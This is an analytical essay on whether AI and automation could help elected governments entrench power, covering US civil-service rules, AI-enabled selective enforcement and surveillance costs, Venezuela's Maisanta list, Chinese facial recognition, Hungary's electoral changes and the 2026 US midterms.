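When an official such as a regional director quietly blocks a lawful policy because he dislikes it, he is overruling an election, and voters can't remove him as they can a president. OPM bases its case for the new rule on this point. It argues that presidents must delegate decisions under hundreds of thousands of legal provisions, and that checking whether officials follow their priorities is extraordinarily difficult. OPM quotes James Madison's "chain of dependence", in which officers at every level depend on the president and the president depends on the community. It also says that supervisors find it very hard to remove people for poor work or misconduct.

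History partly supports OPM. Congress began replacing patronage with competitive examinations in 1883, but civil servants couldn't appeal a dismissal for the next six decades, so a professional civil service has existed without today's protections. OPM also relies on a 1978 law that exempted certain policy-influencing posts from the normal dismissal procedures. Under Biden, OPM read that exemption as covering only political appointees, which is one reason the rule is in court.

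Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for limited government, supports the rule because it says career staff must be accountable to elected administrations and the public (Bannan, 2026, *OPM’s Final “Schedule Policy/Career” Rule is Published*). Schneier and Sanders concede that government AI could let new leaders carry out voters' wishes faster.

This is a strong case for making officials carry out lawful orders, but not for making them obey unlawful ones, and Kupor himself speaks of "lawful orders". A right of appeal protects both the official who obstructs a policy he dislikes and the official who refuses to commit a crime. OPM's rule requires agencies to adopt internal policies against improper dismissals, but this lets agencies judge their own conduct. Appeals could instead go to an independent panel that hears only claims that an order was illegal. That would give presidents most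 of the control they ask for and keep the protection that matters most against a takeover.

Automation could also protect the bureaucracy from elected leaders. The Washington Examiner's September 2026 opinion piece agrees with Trump that the bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire, and warns that AI is making the problem worse. A new president can at least identify an official who still applies the last government's priorities. It is harder to find those priorities in software that a contractor built and nobody on the new president's team understands. Contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed federal AI uses for which Brookings had this information. Salvaggio, who distrusts Trump, also expects automated systems to be slow and difficult to undo.

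Schneier and Sanders seem to claim the opposite when they say that replacing an AI is simple. How simple it is depends on who has access. Someone who controls a system's instructions can change its behaviour in minutes, while someone without access may never learn what the instructions are. Automation can therefore frustrate an elected president if contractors or career staff control the instructions, but it removes a check on him if his appointees control them and nobody else can see them.

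### What to watch

*A few political appointees can change an AI system's instructions on their own.* Contracts, impact assessments and auditors' reports may show who has this power. Small teams run most software, and somebody has to be able to fix a dangerous error quickly, so limiting the power to a few people proves little by itself. The arrangement is more worrying if those people are the leader's appointees and the system decides benefits, audits or prosecutions. A rule that a career lawyer or a second institution must approve each change would be evidence against a takeover, as would publishing the instructions.

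*Nobody keeps a reliable log of the changes.* Contract terms and rules on keeping government records should show what a system stores and for how long. Court cases are a better test, because a judge can order an agency to explain how it reached a decision. Logs are often poor for innocent reasons, such as old software, cost or privacy law. The signal is stronger if an agency switches off logging that already worked, or if records disappear after someone sues, and weaker if the agency can reconstruct a disputed decision, including who changed the instructions and when.

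*Inspectors cannot read the logs.* Signs of this can be public, because inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office publish reports and often complain to Congress when an agency denies them access. Vacant inspector posts are public too. The Lawfare agenda lists mass firings of inspectors general among the current strains on American checks and balances. Presidents may have legitimate reasons to replace an inspector, and agencies may have legitimate reasons to restrict logs that contain medical files or military secrets. If the replacement gets full access, publishes findings that embarrass the government and keeps the job, the check still works.

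*Officials lose their jobs after raising legal objections.* Lawsuits, union statements and testimony to legislators can show what dismissed officials had said and when. The government may answer that they performed poorly or obstructed a lawful policy, and sometimes it will be right. A single case is weak evidence, but a series of dismissals soon after written legal warnings is much stronger. Evidence against the signal includes courts reinstating officials and agencies complying, and senior officials keeping their posts after giving unwelcome legal advice.

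*Consequential AI uses vanish from public lists while agencies keep using them.* An observer can compare one year's inventory with the next, as Brookings did, though some agencies make this harder by not giving entries permanent identification numbers. An entry may also be missing because the agency retired the system, renamed it or followed a new definition. Sanders and Schneier report that since 2016, French law has required agencies to tell people when an algorithm helped decide their case and to let them appeal to a human reviewer. Such rules would make concealment harder. If a government adopts them and people win some of their appeals, people can probably still challenge its automated decisions.

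## Whether the state can single out its opponents

To punish its opponents, a government needs to know who they are and must have officials or software that will act against them. Dictators often don't know who their opponents are. According to Xu (2020), they would rather repress a few committed opponents than the whole population, but they lack the free speech and critical media that inform democratic leaders about citizens. An elected party that turns against its opponents starts with better information, because people have spent years signing petitions, giving money to parties and arguing online under their own names.

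### Broad laws and few inspectors

Tax, safety and licensing rules are so detailed that many people break one without noticing. Most inspectorates, like the benefits agency described earlier, lack the staff to use their full powers.

In a hypothetical country with 1 million small businesses, 600,000 have made some mistake in their paperwork. The tax agency can examine 10,000 businesses a year. Opposition supporters own 20,000, so if the agency picks at random, it examines about 200 of those and fines about 120. To examine all 20,000, its inspectors would have to ignore everyone else for two years, and people would notice.

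An AI system could check all 1 million businesses and find all 600,000 mistakes, including about 12,000 by opposition supporters. The government could then fine those 12,000 and leave the other 588,000 alone. Each owner did break the rule, so each fine looks lawful on its own. The abuse is in choosing whom to fine, and an owner can prove it only with evidence about people the agency spared. American defendants already face this problem. Since the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *United States v. Armstrong*, someone who claims selective prosecution must produce evidence that prosecutors spared similar people before he can get the government's files.

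Fines are one way to harass people without arresting them. The Bulwark's *How Authoritarians Will Use AI* adds travel restrictions, credit checks and zoning rules.

If the agency instead sent a warning letter to all 600,000 businesses, legislators would soon hear complaints about rules that most people break. It is therefore important to find out who gets the letters.

### The price of reading everyone's messages

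Suppose a government wants to read every private message in a country of 100 million adults. If each adult sends 50 messages a day, and each message is 50 tokens long (a token is on average about three-quarters of an English word), that makes 250 billion tokens a day.

In October 2026, the French company Mistral AI listed its Mistral Large 4 model at $1.36 per million tokens read and $4.18 per million tokens written. The table assumes the model reads each person's messages in one daily batch, along with 500 tokens of instructions, and writes a 10-token verdict on that person.

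| Task | Tokens per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the messages | 250 billion | $340,000 |
| Reading the instructions | 50 billion | $68,000 |
| Writing the verdicts | 1 billion | $4,180 |
| Total | 301 billion | About $412,000 |

The yearly cost is about $150 million. Even if the price were ten times higher, many governments could afford it.

A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words. The messages contain about 187.5 billion words, so the government would need almost 1.6 million people reading every day, too many for any government to keep secret. At $15 an hour, their wages would be about $188 million a day, roughly 450 times the cost of the model.

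Machine reading of this kind already exists on a smaller scale. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes Russia's Oculus project, which automatically detects forbidden text online and monitors the people who share it.

The calculation leaves out three large obstacles:

- *Getting the messages.* Many messaging services encrypt messages so that even the company cannot read them. The government would have to break into phones, ban encryption or force companies to redesign their products. Its AI supplier might also forbid domestic surveillance.
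- *Mistakes.* Suppose 10,000 people are organising protests, and the model flags 90% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It would produce 9,000 correct names and about 1 million wrong ones. If checking each name took ten minutes, one day's list would occupy some 21,000 people for a full working day. A government that only wants to frighten people might skip the checks, but it would then punish many of its own supporters.
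- *Acting on the names.* In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) points out that "seeing is not enforcing", because the people who do a regime's coercion can shirk, defect or disobey.

*Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) describes work by Han Zhang on the difficulty of supervising the people who act on surveillance. Rulers have relied on local police and neighbourhood workers to follow up on what cameras reveal, but could rarely tell whether these workers were really patrolling. A ruler could also use tracking software on his own officers, which would make it harder for them to shirk. He may not need officers at all to impose fines or cut benefits.

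### Venezuela's list of petition signers

Governments can do a lot of damage with political data even without AI. Between 2002 and 2003, opponents of Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, organised three petitions for a vote on removing him, and more than 4.7 million people signed at least one. For the third petition, voters had to sign at official stations within a four-day period. Chávez had warned on national television that each signer's name, identity card number and fingerprint would be "registered for history". Nearly 3.5 million people signed anyway. The petition led to a recall vote in August 2004, which Chávez won with over 59%.

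Luis Tascón, a pro-government legislator, published the signers' names on his website. He said he wanted to let people check whether the opposition had forged their signatures. The names from the third petition also went into a computer program called Maisanta, which covered all 12.4 million registered voters. A user could type in someone's identity card number and see whether that person had signed, where they lived and whether they took part in several of the government's social programmes. After the recall vote, copies of the program spread throughout the public sector.

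Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, found that people the list identified as opponents then lost 5% of their earnings, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. An earlier working paper, Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2009), which explains the method, put the fall in employment at 1.5 points. The economists matched the list to a national household survey by birth date, sex and neighbourhood, which gave them a sample of almost 146,000 people. Signers had earned more than non-signers before the petitions, so the economists looked at how the gap changed. The earnings gap was steady from 1997 to 2004 and shrank in 2005, just after the program spread.

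People who signed the third petition lost about 9% of their earnings. Those who signed only the first or second had no measurable loss, although Tascón had put their names online as well. The program showed only the third petition, so this difference is good evidence that officials and employers used the program. A slump in the signers' lines of work probably doesn't explain the loss, because non-signers in the same occupations and industries had no clear fall in earnings. Signers also became less likely to work in the public sector and more likely to have informal jobs, which usually pay less.

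Chávez's threats did not stop the petition, and the punishment came after he had won. The list could still affect the next campaign, because everyone now knew they might be punished for signing.

Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, introduced the "homeland card" in 2017, an identity card with a code that officials can scan. The government presented it as a better way to distribute food and other benefits. Reuters reported in 2018 that the Chinese company ZTE had helped build the card's database, which could hold a person's medical history, benefits, party membership and whether they had voted. At that year's presidential election, ruling-party workers scanned cards at booths near polling stations. The ballot was still secret, but people who relied on government food might have been afraid to vote against Maduro in case it was not. Researchers have measured the card's effects less precisely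 than Maisanta's.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of whether surveillance AI suppresses protest. It covers facial recognition in China in the 2010s, before language models could read messages cheaply. It combines news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost 3 million government contracts.

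They found that the police and other security agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest. Where unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically differ), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused unrest. To avoid this problem, the economists used the weather, because local conditions such as thunderstorms affected whether people protested when there was unrest elsewhere in China. They checked whether similar weather led to less unrest where police already had more facial recognition.

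One standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter, so an area where such weather would normally bring four extra incidents could expect three. Where police had built up both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services.

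Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after they bought the technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI can reduce how many people a government needs to control a population.

The result is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. In two of the four main versions of the calculation, the quarter reduction is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The AI purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so areas with more AI may have differed in ways the economists did not measure. The economists do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

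Newer research is mixed. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* notes that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising as digital control has deepened. Surveillance hasn't ended protest there, but this doesn't refute Martin Beraja and his co-authors, since there might have been even more dissent without the technology. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that surveillance makes people more obedient at first, but the effect fades as they get used to it and learn what they can get away with.

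*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for a 2026 conference, suggests that earlier findings conflict because researchers have treated very different technologies as one. Visible cameras make people restrain themselves or move elsewhere, while other systems let the authorities identify particular people and intervene. As its title indicates, the paper treats the second effect as stronger. That would explain why cameras did so little on their own in Beraja's data, and it would mean that a government gains most from surveillance when its police will act on what they learn.

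Elected governments can buy the same tools. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home. These imports coincide with declines in the quality of the countries' institutions, but they may not cause the declines, because a government already set on weakening its institutions might also buy more surveillance.

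### Six systems in six countries

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) looked at whether the features that make AI useful for repression are specific to dictatorships. They chose six AI systems used for surveillance, policing or similar purposes that came from different kinds of regime and had enough public documentation in English. They followed each from the original idea through purchase, testing and use, and looked for six characteristics of authoritarian rule.

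| Characteristic | Meaning | One example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive capacity | The executive monopolises force and other compulsion | *Lavender* (Israel) recommended targets in Gaza with a reported error rate of 10% |
| Accountability erosion | Oversight weakens or disappears | British police decide largely for themselves how to use *facial recognition vans* |
| Symbolic safeguards | Checks exist, but nobody really enforces them | American police give vague reasons for searching *Flock Safety's* number-plate records |
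| Information control | The state monopolises or manipulates information, including through invasive monitoring | China's *IJOP* combines medical, location and phone data on Uyghurs in Xinjiang |
| Anticipatory repression | The state coerces people before they act | Moscow police used *Sfera*, a face-payment system for the metro, to arrest past protesters before holidays |
| Boundary control | The state disadvantages or excludes particular groups | Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, *SlimmeCheck*, wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |

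Jeba Sania and her co-authors found that these features followed no clear pattern by regime type, though they had expected sharp differences between democracies and autocracies. Both kinds of government linked large databases, used civilian records for policing and left gaps in oversight. The systems did not need to be very advanced. IJOP collected data with sophisticated cameras, but simple rules determined whom the authorities detained.

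Six cases are too few to show how common any of this is. The researchers also picked systems already suspected of enabling repression, and left the features that might prevent it for later work. Tim Bernard observes in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (2026) that information control and anticipatory repression appeared mostly in the Chinese and Russian systems, while symbolic safeguards were more of a problem in the American and Israeli ones.

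The outcomes also differed. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck in a pilot, published the results and scrapped it because it performed worse than the existing process. By 2022, Moscow's police had detained 141 people for protesting after identifying them through Sfera, which is still expanding. The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that democracies can build such systems too. It doesn't show that they are as bad as other governments at getting rid of them.

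### Merged databases in the United States

American agencies have traditionally kept tax, health, benefit and immigration records apart, partly because the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts sharing. In a March 2025 order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, President Trump told agencies to share their unclassified records with designated officials and sought full access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The administration argued that separate databases hide fraud and duplicate payments. This is a reasonable concern, since one agency may keep paying a person whose death another has recorded.

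Judges have treated each database differently. In June 2025, the Supreme Court let DOGE staff use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued; three justices dissented. In August, District Judge Vince Chhabria stopped immigration officials from using Medicaid data from the states that had sued. In December, he let them use basic details such as addresses, which he thought the law clearly permitted, but not medical information.

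The sharpest conflict was over tax records. An April 2025 agreement let Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ask the tax agency for the addresses of people it was investigating. One district judge declined to block the agreement because the law allows such sharing for criminal investigations. ICE then asked about roughly 1.28 million people and received about 47,000 addresses. In November, District Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly suspended the sharing, finding that it had probably broken the law on taxpayer confidentiality. An agreement that looks lawful can therefore be carried out unlawfully, and a judge may discover this only after the data has been shared.

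ICE has also bought tools to use such data. In April 2025 it awarded the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, which helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. ICE officers also carry a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that identifies people by their faces. Flock Safety's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and Sania and colleagues report that informal arrangements with local police let federal agencies get around state limits on number-plate data. The government justifies all this by its duty to enforce immigration law, and Trump campaigned on doing so.

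Immigration enforcement tools matter here because they also hold data on citizens, and because the administration has used immigration powers against people for their political views, although deporting people who are in the country illegally does not itself make a party harder to vote out. In September 2025, District Judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics over pro-Palestinian speech. The government denied having any such policy. Officials testified that analysts had checked some 5,000 names, many from a website that profiles critics of Israel, and that managers had moved staff from other work to do it. Today's language models could search the same 5,000 people's public posts in minutes, without managers having to reassign staff.

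### Signs of selective enforcement

*Enforcement rates differ by political affiliation.* Many American states record voters' party registration, and campaigns must disclose their larger donors. A government could use those records to choose targets. Researchers can check for this by matching the same records to court cases, published fines, refused licences and cancelled grants. Tax audits are confidential, so evidence of bias in them would have to come from inspectors or lawsuits.

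Suppose an agency audits 3% of the opposition's donors and 1% of the ruling party's. The opposition's donors may be richer or own more complicated businesses, so researchers should compare people with similar incomes and trades. They should also check whether the gap appeared after the government changed, as opponents' earnings in Venezuela fell after Maisanta. If audits of opposition donors find fewer mistakes than audits of other people, the agency is probably choosing those donors on weaker grounds. The evidence of targeting is weaker if the gap disappears in a fair comparison, or if the agency also pursues the ruling party's biggest donors.

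*Officials can see people's political activity next to their benefits or job records.* Privacy notices, software contracts and leaked screenshots may show which records a government has joined. US agencies must publish notices about many of their databases, and the Justice Department's requests for state voter rolls are another reason to read them. Election officials have honest reasons to publish or compare lists, such as finding forged signatures or people registered twice. The signal is weaker if staff who handle benefits cannot open the political data and if the government deletes that data after the check.

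*Police use data for a purpose the government never announced.* Arrest records, defence lawyers, public-records requests and logs of who searched a database and why can reveal this. Some unannounced uses are harmless, such as using a metro camera to find a murderer, and an officer may write only "investigation" in a log because they are busy. Repeated searches for protesters, journalists or candidates are much harder to explain. The signal is weaker if judges refuse some requests, departments punish officers for improper searches, or governments scrap a system after a critical audit.

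*Security agencies buy surveillance tools after protests.* Procurement databases show what an agency bought and when, so observers can compare the dates with records of protests and crime. Such purchases often have an innocent explanation. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, found that crime fell faster in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, so a mayor may buy cameras because residents want safer streets. The signal is weaker if purchases follow crime rates rather than protests, or if police must get a warrant before identifying people in a crowd.

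## Whether voters, courts and legislatures can still stop the government

A government can know exactly who its opponents are and still lose an election to them. In 2026, two ruling parties lost elections they had worked hard to tilt. Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, after 16 years in office, and American voters took both chambers of Congress away from the Republicans. People still ran both elections, so the results are weaker evidence about a state that has automated that work.

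### How Fidesz rewrote Hungary's rules

In April 2010, Fidesz and a small ally won 53% of the party-list vote and 68% of the seats, under rules that earlier parliaments had written. Two-thirds of Hungary's single-chamber parliament can change the constitution, so Fidesz and its ally could do so without opposition votes. They passed a new constitution in 2011 and a new electoral law at the end of that year.

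The law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199. Districts elect 106 members and national party lists fill the other 93. Four changes helped Fidesz:

- *One round of voting.* Under the old rules, a district candidate without a majority usually faced a run-off, in which opponents could unite behind one challenger. Now whoever has the most votes wins at once, so a divided opposition loses.
- *New districts.* Fidesz wrote the boundaries into law. Left-leaning districts tended to hold more voters than right-leaning ones, so each left-wing vote counted for less.
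- *Votes from abroad.* Ethnic Hungarians who had never lived in Hungary could vote by post, and about 95% of them chose Fidesz in 2014. Emigrants who still had a Hungarian address had to travel to an embassy or consulate.
- *Winner compensation.* Suppose a candidate wins a district by 20,000 votes to 12,000. The loser's 12,000 votes go to his party's national list, which is a common way to make up for wasted votes. Hungary also gives the winner's list the 7,999 votes that the winner didn't need, so a party that has already won the district gets help with the list seats too.

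| Election | Fidesz share of list vote | Fidesz share of seats | Bonus in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (old rules) | 53% | 68% | 15 |
| 2014 | 45% | 67% | 22 |
| 2018 | 49% | 67% | 18 |
| 2022 | 54% | 68% | 14 |

In 2014, Fidesz's vote share fell by about 8 points, but the party kept its two-thirds majority with 133 seats, the exact minimum. Kim Lane Scheppele, a legal scholar at Princeton, estimated that winner compensation alone gave Fidesz six of those seats. Without them, Fidesz would still have governed comfortably, but it could not have changed the constitution without votes from other parties.

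Fidesz used the same majority to change the courts. Each parliamentary party used to have one seat on the committee that nominated Constitutional Court judges. Fidesz changed the committee so that it could pick the nominees itself, and enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. When the court struck down a retroactive tax, parliament took away most of the court's power to review budget and tax laws. Parliament also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out roughly a tenth of them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that this was unlawful age discrimination, but many of those judges never got their senior posts back.

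The media changed hands more slowly. The Fidesz majority elected every member of a new Media Council, which could fine broadcasters and award radio frequencies. State advertising went mostly to pro-government outlets. In 2018, pro-government owners gave more than 400 news outlets to one foundation, and the government exempted the deal from competition review. Hungarians could still read critical news online, but villagers who relied on state television and the regional paper would rarely come across it.

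### How Orbán lost

Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, broke with the party in early 2024 and built up a new one, Tisza. In April 2026, Tisza won just over half of the vote and more than two-thirds of the seats, and Orbán conceded the same night. The single-round rule had favoured Fidesz while its opponents were split, but it favoured Tisza once almost all of them backed that party.

Voters seem to have had ordinary reasons. In *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt, 2026), the Hungarian-born professor Lorinc Redei lists falling living standards, high inflation and terrible hospitals. A government that controls most of the news can hide a court-packing law from many voters, but they can see the state of their local hospital for themselves.

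Magyar also had immunity from prosecution as a member of the European Parliament, which refused Hungarian requests to lift it. If it had agreed, a court might have kept him off the ballot. Opposition leaders elsewhere might lack such protection. Hungary therefore shows that a heavily entrenched party can still lose power, but it is a weaker guide to countries whose courts are not subject to any outside authority.

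The size of Tisza's victory mattered too. Constitutional Court judges serve 12 years, and Fidesz had put many important policies into laws that only a two-thirds majority can change. If Tisza had won 55% of the seats, Fidesz would have kept part of its power, because Tisza would have had to govern under Fidesz's rules and with Fidesz's judges.

### What the Trump administration tried

American elections are harder to control from the centre. The former federal judge John Jones points out in *Justice Department's Interference Before Midterms Was Unsuccessful, Unprofessional and Unprecedented* (Schalit, 2026) that the Constitution lets the states run elections and lets Congress regulate federal ones, but mentions no role for the executive. President Trump nevertheless issued executive orders on voter registration and postal voting, starting in March 2025. In November 2025, a year before the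 vote, *How could Trump interfere in the midterms?* (Parks, 2025) found officials of both parties preparing for federal interference without knowing what form it would take.

*Inside Trump's Effort to “Take Over” the Midterm Elections* (Clark and Fifield, 2026) counted at least 75 nonpartisan career federal staff who had gone by then. Political appointees had come in, including ten people who had helped Trump try to overturn the 2020 election.

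The largest effort concerned voter rolls, the states' lists of registered voters. *Election interference didn't simply disappear on its own* (Klas, 2026) reports that the Justice Department sued 30 states for confidential records. It wanted to compare the rolls with federal databases and tell states to remove suspected noncitizens. A government could have honest reasons to check, since noncitizen voting is illegal and every large list contains mistakes. The Department of Homeland Security claimed more than 250,000 potential noncitizens in four states, but the numbers fell sharply when states checked them. *Why the Trump Election Interference Strategy Failed* (Bauer, 2026) reports that Nevada officials reviewed thousands of alleged cases and found none. Bob Bauer was White House counsel under Barack Obama, so he is not a neutral observer, but the libertarian Cato Institute's *Election Policy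 Roundup #34* makes a similar comparison. By the eve of the election, according to the roundup, the Justice Department had charged only about 236 people with offences related to voting fraud since Trump took office.

In October, a federal judge in Washington struck down the whole voter-roll project as unlawful. According to *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue* (Joffe-Block, 2026), another judge ruled on the night before the election that the government had no authority to send election officials lists of supposed noncitizens, and that doing so violated the Privacy Act. The Justice Department has appealed the October ruling.

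In mid-October, federal officials said they had found 20,000 "likely" noncitizens on California's voter rolls, and the Justice Department sued to stop the state from counting their ballots. Its lawyers later conceded that the list had a high error rate. A district judge, an appeals panel and the Supreme Court all refused to block the count, the Supreme Court in a single sentence the day before the vote. But that night a different appeals panel lifted an order that had barred the administration from demanding that officials set ballots aside and from threatening to prosecute them if they refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of election day interference fizzle* (2026). *The Trump administration's threats to prosecute election officials have stoked fear* (Nissenbaum, 2026) describes federal agents going to election offices to press officials to set ballots aside.

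Two men named Dan Sullivan were on Alaska's Senate ballot, one of them the Republican incumbent. People linked to the campaign of his Democratic opponent, Mary Peltola, were behind the second candidacy, so Republicans had good reason to complain. The administration asked a court to stop Alaska from certifying the result if the incumbent lost. GZERO Media reported that a judge threw the case out. According to the Cato Institute, the government later asked to withdraw the case and avoid sanctions, and news organisations projected that Peltola had won more votes than all the other candidates combined.

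Republican states also redrew their congressional districts at Trump's urging. Republicans hoped to gain as many as nine seats in Florida and Texas, but Democrats won some of the districts Republicans had targeted, the Associated Press reported. A partisan map can fail if it spreads a party's voters too thinly. Suppose a party has 54% of a state's voters, spread over ten equal districts. A cautious map gives it 62% in six districts and 42% in four. A greedy map gives it 54% in all ten. If its support falls by five points everywhere, it keeps all six seats on the cautious map but loses all ten on the greedy one.

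### The vote and the dispute since

About 123 million people voted on or before 3 November 2026. No immigration agents stood at polling places, no FBI agents seized ballots, and around a thousand federal monitors caused little disruption. Early counts gave the Democrats at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and about 258 of 435 House seats. That night, Trump told Fox News and The New York Times that he would accept the results, and losing Republican candidates around the country conceded.

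Trump accepted the midterm results for less than a week. Truthdig's *Election Denialism Is Losing Steam, But It's Not Dead Yet* quotes his post of 9 November: "Does anybody really believe that this 'Election' was honest." He offered no evidence of irregularities, according to AFP's *Trump revives election fraud claims after crushing midterm defeat* (2026). Two weeks later, Michigan's Board of State Canvassers, made up of two Democrats and two Republicans, unanimously certified the results, according to CBS News' *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifiy midterm electon results* (2026).

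Republican voters are less sure than Republican officials that the midterms were fair. WKAR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026) reports a University of California San Diego poll in which 66% of Americans but only 46% of Republican voters thought the midterms were free and fair. About 52% of Republicans trusted the count, compared with more than 80% after Trump's victory in 2024 and 22% after his defeat in 2020. Supporters of the losing side usually lose some trust, but Thad Kousser, who helped run the poll, thinks a swing of about 10 points would be healthier than one of 30.

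The Justice Department has dropped its California lawsuit but has not withdrawn the grand jury subpoenas it sent to several counties there. Attorney General Todd Blanche says investigations will continue regardless of the result. An election official who resisted the administration in October may therefore still have legal bills next spring.

### Why the feared interference did not happen

Huseman (2026), in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump's midterm threats never fully materialized*, considers the courts, election officials' preparations and the margin of defeat. Each explains a different part of what happened.

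Court rulings best explain why the administration's legal plans failed. By mid-October, at least 34 district court decisions had blocked its efforts. Democratic presidents had appointed 22 of the judges and Republican presidents 12, including eight appointed by Trump. Steven Levitsky, who had called the United States competitive authoritarian, told NPR that lawyers and judges deserved much of the credit. But a court can only rule on what a government does or announces. Trump never sent troops to polling places, so no judge had to decide whether he could.

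Preparation made election interference harder. The election law scholar Rick Hasen credits "a ton of hard work" by lawyers, election administrators and civil society. In *Former CISA Director Chris Krebs discusses the security of the midterm elections* (Inskeep, 2026), Krebs, who led the federal agency for election security until Trump fired him in 2020, points to paper ballots and to election officials in 96,000 jurisdictions. A government that wanted to change a national result would need to interfere in many places at once. But nobody can yet show that these preparations deterred anyone, and Jessica Huseman reports that the election officials themselves don't know whether they did.

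Brendan Nyhan of Bright Line Watch and Jonathan Diaz, a voting-rights lawyer who fought the administration in court, both emphasise the size of the majority. Overturning the result in one close state might have decided control of the chamber if the winning party had 51 seats, but not with 54. This is a good explanation of why Republicans conceded so quickly, but a much weaker one of why no agents appeared at the polls, because nobody knew the result while people were still voting.

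Trump may also have decided that the extreme measures weren't worth it. Bauer suggests that public anger over immigration sweeps, advice from White House lawyers and resistance from local Republicans may all have played a part, but says historians will need documents and witnesses to find out. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board thinks the fears were a "partisan panic attack". Homeland Security Newswire's *It Was Failed Election Meddling, Not Absence of Election Meddling* replies that the administration did file the lawsuits and make the threats. Both could be partly right, since a president can try to win in court without planning to seize ballots.

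A wide margin is the least reliable protection. Nyhan thinks voters were rejecting Trump's handling of the economy and the war in Iran far more than his attacks on democracy. This fits the earlier evidence that few voters abandon their party over abuses. In 2028, the presidency could depend on a few thousand votes in two or three states, and the same subpoenas and lists could then matter a great deal.

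### Whether AI can change enough votes

If AI could win over voters in large numbers, a ruling party wouldn't need to bend the rules. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are important evidence because most persuasion studies only measure what people say they think.

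*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Kobi Hackenburg and other colleagues, helps explain how AI persuades people. Almost 77,000 British adults took part in experiments with 19 AI models, covering 707 political issues. The researchers measured agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale and compared people who had discussed it with an AI to people who had not. The most persuasive set-up shifted opinions by about 16 points. Training a model specifically to persuade helped much more than tailoring its arguments to the individual. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the most persuasive versions were less accurate. In one experiment, roughly two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

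People's choice of candidate is harder to influence than their opinion on a single issue. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to an AI model before the 2024 election. A model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, where fewer people had such fixed views of the candidates, similar conversations moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

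The larger difficulty is getting people to listen. Participants in an experiment agree to the conversation, often for payment, and hear only one side during it. Suppose 10 million voters are evenly split and a party's chatbot gets one in ten of the other side's 5 million supporters to talk to it. If it converts 5% of those 500,000 people, or 25,000, and only two-fifths of them still support the party on election day, the party gains 10,000 votes. The other side loses the same number, so the margin changes by 20,000 votes, or 0.2% of the total. That could decide a very close election but not one like Hungary's or America's in 2026.

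Conventional campaigns seem to change few votes. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on whom people chose in a general election. AI conversations may persuade more voters than leaflets do, but none of the laboratory results comes from a real contest in which both sides fought for the same voters. There is little sign that AI had a decisive effect on the 2026 elections. Fidesz used AI-generated videos against Magyar and lost. Krebs said Russia tried to mislead Americans with such videos, but still rated the election as secure as any in recent years.

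If citizens already used an official AI assistant for their taxes and benefits, a ruling party could get its message to them by slanting the assistant's answers. Unlike an opposition party, it would not need to persuade people to start a conversation.

### Whether the government obeys the courts

U.S. courts have often ruled against the government, so an observer can check whether it obeys them. In July 2025, The Washington Post examined 337 lawsuits against the administration's policies. Judges had ruled against the government in 165 of them, and in 57 of those (about 35%) opponents or judges had accused it of defying or frustrating the court. The accusations ranged from missed deadlines and misleading statements to outright defiance. Because these were accusations rather than findings, the true rate of disobedience was probably lower, although the Post would have missed any disobedience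 that nobody noticed.

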